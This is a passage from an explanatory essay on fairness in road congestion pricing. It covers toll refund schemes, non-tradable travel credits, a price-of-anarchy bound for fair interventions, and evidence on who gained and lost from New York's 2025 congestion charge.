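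But equal refunds can also widen differences between groups. In the hills-and-coast example, the equilibrium is already efficient, with trips of 3.5 hours for hill residents and 1.5 hours for coast residents. Marginal-cost tolls would charge the two groups 3.5 and 1.5, and an equal refund would return 2.5 to each person. The combined cost of travel time and tolls, minus the refund, would rise to 4.5 for hill residents and fall to 0.5 for coast residents, without saving any time. The scheme of Jalota and colleagues avoids this by returning each group's tolls to that group.

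Requiring a refund scheme to harm no group also limits how much it can reduce inequality. Jalota and colleagues give an example where rich travellers have their own road, which takes half an hour, and poor travellers use a separate copy of Pigou's roads. The scheme cannot transfer money from the rich to the poor, because that would harm the rich. Even at the optimum with a full refund, the poor lose an average of three quarters of an hour's income and the rich lose half an hour's. Inequality is lower than it would be without tolls, but still higher than before anyone travelled.

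The two papers are consistent, since one is about tolls alone and the other about tolls with refunds. Adding refunds requires much more of the toll collector, who has to know each group's income, value of time, origin and destination. The result with refunds also assumes that people ignore the refund when they choose a route, which is reasonable if everyone in a group receives the same amount whichever road they take.

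### Credits instead of money

A coordinator can keep wealth from giving travellers an advantage by charging in credits that they cannot buy or sell. In the 1.8-hour example, the short road could cost one credit and the long road could earn nine. Anyone who travels regularly then has to take the long road on one trip in ten, whatever their income. This has the same result as rotating people through the long road, except that travellers can choose which days they take it and avoid, for example, the morning of a job interview.

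In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a similar system called karma, in which people who give way to others earn a claim to go first later. In 2024, Leonardo Pedroso and colleagues studied artificial currencies for travellers who contribute different amounts to congestion, such as drivers of cars and lorries.

Credits work best when the same people compete for the same roads repeatedly. Someone who makes a trip only once can't use the credits they earn. Credits would also do little for the villagers whose only road fills with city traffic under optimal routing, because they have no choice of route, but money could compensate them for the delay.

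### Does charging everyone equally cost efficiency?

Charging identical travellers different tolls, or closing a road to only some of them, can improve the result when travellers are counted one by one. It has no advantage when each traveller is negligible and everyone makes the same trip, because uniform tolls already produce the optimum.

Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan (2023), in *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games*, call an intervention fair if it treats identical travellers identically. Suppose 100 such travellers choose among 100 identical roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has users. At the optimum, each person has a road to themselves and needs 1 minute. Under any fair intervention, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses at random with the same probabilities. Even if they are equally likely to choose each road, each person shares a road with 0.99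 others on average and needs an average of 1.99 minutes. As the numbers of travellers and roads grow together, the ratio of this average to the optimal time approaches 2.

No fair intervention can therefore guarantee a price of anarchy below 2 for linear functions. Fischer and colleagues found tolls that achieve this limit. Without tolls, the worst case is at least 5/2. For polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 4, the limits are 5, 15 and 52. These guarantees cover equilibria where people choose at random. If the 100 travellers each took a separate road, none of them would want to switch, and the routing would be optimal without any intervention.

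An unfair coordinator could assign each of the 100 travellers a road, but in more complicated networks a good assignment is hard to find. Fischer and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a total closer to the optimum than these limits, whether or not the method is fair. So if the coordinator needs a method that works quickly on every network, treating travellers equally does not worsen the worst-case guarantee. But equal treatment here means only that the same rules apply to everyone, and two identical travellers who face the same tolls can still end up with different travel times.

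### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have had to pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. Low-income residents pay half after their first ten trips in a month. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 per trip, and passengers of services such as Uber pay $1.50. According to *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026), 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11%.

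Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data to compare New York with other American cities. They estimate that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. Traffic also sped up on many roads outside it, since people who no longer drive to Manhattan stay off the roads that lead there. Their draft slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, contain daily totals for different kinds of trip, which the table converts into averages per trip, with an hour valued at $40.

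| Kind of trip | Trips per day | Time saved per trip | Average charge | Gain per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car, charged | 274,000 | 2.8 minutes | $7.90 | −$6.00 |
| Private car, not charged | 27.3 million | 12 seconds | – | $0.13 |
| Taxi or Uber, charged | 319,000 | 1.9 minutes | about $1 | $0.35 |
| Taxi or Uber, not charged | 381,000 | 14 seconds | – | $0.15 |

Most drivers who pay the charge therefore lose, before counting any benefit from the revenue. In a revised version, Cook and colleagues estimate that these drivers gain only if they value an hour at more than $153. Drivers as a whole gain at least $14.3 million a week if an hour is worth $40, because so many people save a few seconds without paying. Taxi passengers do better than people in their own cars because they pay much less to use the same streets.

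The first version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025) found that trips to the zone became 8% to 9% faster from neighbourhoods at every income level. But the same time saving is worth less money to a poorer driver. For a driver who values an hour at $15, saving 2.8 minutes is worth 70 cents, so paying the $9 charge leaves them $8.30 worse off, or $3.80 with the low-income discount. A driver who values an hour at $200 gains slightly, because the saving is worth $9.33. Gemici and colleagues predict this pattern for people making the same trip. Whether the charge increases inequality across the region also depends on who drives into Manhattan. These drivers range from affluent people to lower-income workers with few alternatives, according to *Resources*, an environmental policy magazine.

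Traffic initially slowed in some places. Within the Bronx, it was 2.5% slower in the first two months, although trips from there to the zone were faster. The later slides, with data up to June 2025, show higher speeds in the Bronx too.

People who don't drive have also gained. The Regional Plan Association (2025), a research and advocacy group, reported that bus trip times had fallen by 17% at the Lincoln Tunnel and 48% at the Holland Tunnel. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, found that ambulances responded faster in the zone, with little sign of delays in nearby areas. Fortune (2026) reported that response times fell by 63 to 70 seconds per call.

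Some of the gains may not last. Streetsblog NYC (2026), which supports the charge, reports that the early increase in taxi and Uber speeds shrank as more cars, especially Ubers, filled the space. The time savings also leave out people who stopped driving to Manhattan. Someone who now takes the train avoids the charge but may have a longer or less convenient trip.

New York's use of the revenue falls between what the two theoretical papers assume. The city's transit authority expects about $15 billion for subways, buses and commuter trains, so the money benefits travellers, but not necessarily those who paid. In the draft figures, drivers of private cars pay about $2.2 million a day in tolls and are $1.7 million a day worse off after counting the time they save. Returning their tolls would therefore leave them about $0.5 million a day better off as a group, but would take the toll money away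 from public transport.
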